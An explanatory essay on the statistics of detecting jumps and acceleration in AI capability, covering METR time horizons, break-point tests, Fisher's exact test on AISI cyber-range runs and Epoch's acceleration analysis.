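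Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of five hours. If time horizons double every six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend, Opus 4.6 should have reached 6.7 hours. Its estimate was 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66, so both the old trend and a much bigger jump than anyone had claimed were still possible. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that the forecast had been too conservative. That judgment is reasonable, although the measurement alone can't establish it.

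The interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they take humans. METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add little information. GPT-5, for example, always passed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed another third.

### Choosing the break after seeing the data

Analysts often notice a bend in a chart and then test whether the trend changed at that point. Choosing the point from the chart is another way of searching many places, so the test needs a stricter cutoff.

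To test for a shift in the average at a date fixed in advance, analysts usually square the z for the difference between the two periods. The 5% cutoff for this statistic is 1.96², or 3.8. If they instead try every date in the middle 70% of a long series and keep the largest statistic, the cutoff has to be about 8.7. The z then has to reach about 2.95, roughly what the Šidák correction requires for 16 independent tests. The economist Donald Andrews published this cutoff as 8.85 in 1993 and corrected it to 8.68 in 2003.

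Most capability series are too short for these cutoffs, but the probability that a pattern arose by chance is easy to calculate directly. If eight models are equally capable and their scores differ only by luck, the probability that the last four all score higher than the first four is 1/70, or 1.4%. Seeing that split is good evidence of a shift if the analyst named it in advance. But if the analyst would have accepted any split in which every later model outscores every earlier one, with at least two models on each side, the probability of finding one by chance is 9.6%.

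When the series already has an upward trend, simulation is the simplest way to find the cutoff for a significant break. The analyst fits one straight line to the data, generates thousands of artificial series with the same scatter around that line, and finds the largest break in each. The real break is significant only if at most 5% of the artificial breaks are at least as large.

### Jumps that come from the test

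Even a score far outside the prediction interval may not reflect a jump in ability. Tests that are too hard hide progress until it suddenly appears. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. If the next model solves a few, the chart for that tier will show an ability appearing from nowhere, although the other tiers show it has been growing. (The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best.)

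Tests that are too easy can hide a jump in capability. In May 2026, METR warned on its page that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged the model roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. A larger-than-expected improvement might have produced the same results on those tasks.

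All-or-nothing scoring can turn smooth progress into a cliff. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and a model fails the whole task if it fails any one of them:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a solid improvement when measured by average steps, but a new ability when measured by finished attacks.

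In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that seemed absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of scoring rule produced many of these jumps. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. On one large benchmark, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

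Wei answered that a nearly correct sum is still wrong, and that people often care about exact answers. Du and colleagues (2024) also found that some gains are abrupt even with smoother scores. On some tasks, models stayed at chance level until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold. Partial credit is still more useful for forecasting, since it shows progress before the first complete success. But the all-or-nothing score may matter more for judging danger, because an attacker who completes 22 of 32 steps hasn't taken over the network.

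A change in the test setup can change a score as much as a new model does. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. A chart that shows earlier models on the standard setup should use the 70.3% score, unless those models are rerun with setups adapted to them.

The compute limit is also part of the setup. AISI found that raising this limit for agents changes both their measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. Analysts should therefore compare models at several compute limits, much as red teams should report success rates at several numbers of attempts.

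Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR badly needed longer tasks, but its old and new estimates belong on one trend line only if it has rerun some older models on the new tasks. Some older models also need to be re-estimated when METR changes the judge or corrects its analysis, as it did in March 2026 when it fixed a fitting mistake.

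Reporting only the best result creates false jumps. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the model's average. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once", which isn't comparable with an average success rate.

Charts of the best model so far select in the same way. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots the running maximum of METR's estimates for 26 models. A running maximum can't fall, and even if all 26 models were equally capable and differed only through measurement error, the chart would show about four records, including the first model. Missing models can also exaggerate a jump, since leaving out a model that would have been halfway up makes the next step look twice as high. In May 2026, METR had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

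### Five failures, then five passes

A few runs can be enough to show a large difference between two models. Suppose one model fails all five runs of a task and its successor passes all five. If the two models were equally good, the five passes would be equally likely to fall on any five of the ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, and only one of them gives every pass to the new model. Fisher's exact test therefore gives this result a probability of 1/252, or about 0.4%.

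With four runs each, the probability is 1/70, and with three each it is 1/20, which barely reaches the 5% level. The test shows that the new model is better but gives a poor idea of how much better. Five passes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

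The comparison with Sol hardly depends on how many times Sol tried:

| Failed attempts by Sol | Probability by chance, against 12 passes in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 455 |
| 5 | 1 in 6,188 |
| 12 | 1 in 2.7 million |

Chance is still an unlikely explanation if we count GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure. Astra would then have passed 11 of 12 runs. Even if we compare that with just two runs by Sol, both failures, the probability of such a split arising by chance would be 3.3%.

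Chance therefore can't explain the result, but the result applies only to one network under one set of conditions. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompting. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, the safeguards were off, and no security team was defending the network. Twelve more runs on this network wouldn't show how the models would do on a different one. Irregular's tests are more useful here because they found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on other targets.

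Success rates on Zero Energy don't separate the two Astra models, since both are at the ceiling, but solution times do. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. The five hours in the headline come from the fastest of 12 runs.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. By Fisher's test, two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour 18% of the time. Showing that the success rate had really doubled from 30% to 60% would take about 40 runs of each version.

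Even the first complete solution of The Last Ones was weak evidence of a jump in capability on its own. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.6 finished none of 10. If the two models were equally capable, there would be a 10.5% chance that all three completions came from Mythos. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that Mythos was stronger, because it includes progress in the attempts that didn't finish.

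An exact test compares two models, so it can't show that progress sped up. Sol's failures and Astra's successes would fit either a sudden jump or a steady trend that happened to pass the difficulty of this network between the two releases. To tell these apart, AISI would need results from several earlier models on a test that they could partly complete.

### Counting the evidence for acceleration

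To show that AI progress is accelerating, one has to show that the slope of the trend has changed, which is harder to establish than a jump. In one of the more careful attempts, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve, fitted to earlier models, predicted later ones. Flexible curves that only follow past noise tend to do worse on this test. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis in ways that keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

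Three of the four measures, Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and a maths index, had sped up rather than following a single straight line since 2023. Two lines fitted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Splitting models by type is safer than searching for the date that fits best, though Epoch already knew that reasoning models had done well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to write working code, showed no acceleration. But it had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

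The three positive measures all reflect a single change, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. They cover largely the same models and mostly test programming and maths, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. The evidence for that change is good, but it doesn't show that progress has kept accelerating since. Epoch found several other curves that fit nearly as well and give different forecasts.

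More recent scores on the general index show no obvious acceleration, though they don't settle the matter. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. That's a gain of 20 points in about 14 months, then 16 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in roughly the next year. This check is crude because it compares only two intervals between three models.

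*METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many forecasters to expect faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the same range as values that wouldn't surprise METR. That makes the range an expert judgment, which lacks the statistical guarantee of a calculated confidence interval.

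Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR's access gives its judgment more weight than an outsider's reading of a chart, but the claim still describes only one change of pace at one company over one year. A company that started behind its competitors can also speed up without the best models improving any faster.

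There can be even less evidence about an individual model. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Of these, only the task result was measured independently.

A trend estimated from a short series can change a lot within months, as AISI's estimates for cyberattacks show. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The two estimates use overlapping data, so they shouldn't be counted as independent measurements of speed. The next few models could change the estimate substantially again.

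*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose research experiments, found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. By October, that amounted to only about three doublings, all measured on the same eight tasks. A constant doubling time gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so this is evidence of very fast progress but not of acceleration.

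Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. Like METR's assessment of Anthropic, this result covers a single company, and it is self-reported. There may also have been too few models to detect a change.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI performance on real work lags far behind the charts. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark time horizons as forecasts about jobs, but it doesn't show whether either series sped up. Naam's claim about growth covers only OpenAI's figures from June to October, which is too short a period to establish a trend. Kinniment, Shetty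 and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

The largest jump by far is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The earlier record was four in a year. At that pace, the expected number in six months is two, and the Poisson probability of 32 or more is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

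The 32 solutions aren't independent, since one new model or method may have produced many of them. If they came in only four batches of eight, the expected number of batches at the old pace would be 0.25, and the probability of four or more would be about 1 in 7,500. So the jump is real even if it contains just four independent events.

It's unclear whether the models' ability jumped. A problem counts as either solved or unsolved, so a steady rise in ability could produce a sudden wave of solutions once models became good enough. Companies also began aiming their models at famous problems, which increased the number of attempts. Giving older models the same problems and the same amount of computing would help separate the effect of better models from that of greater effort, and the older models' partial results would show how close they had come.
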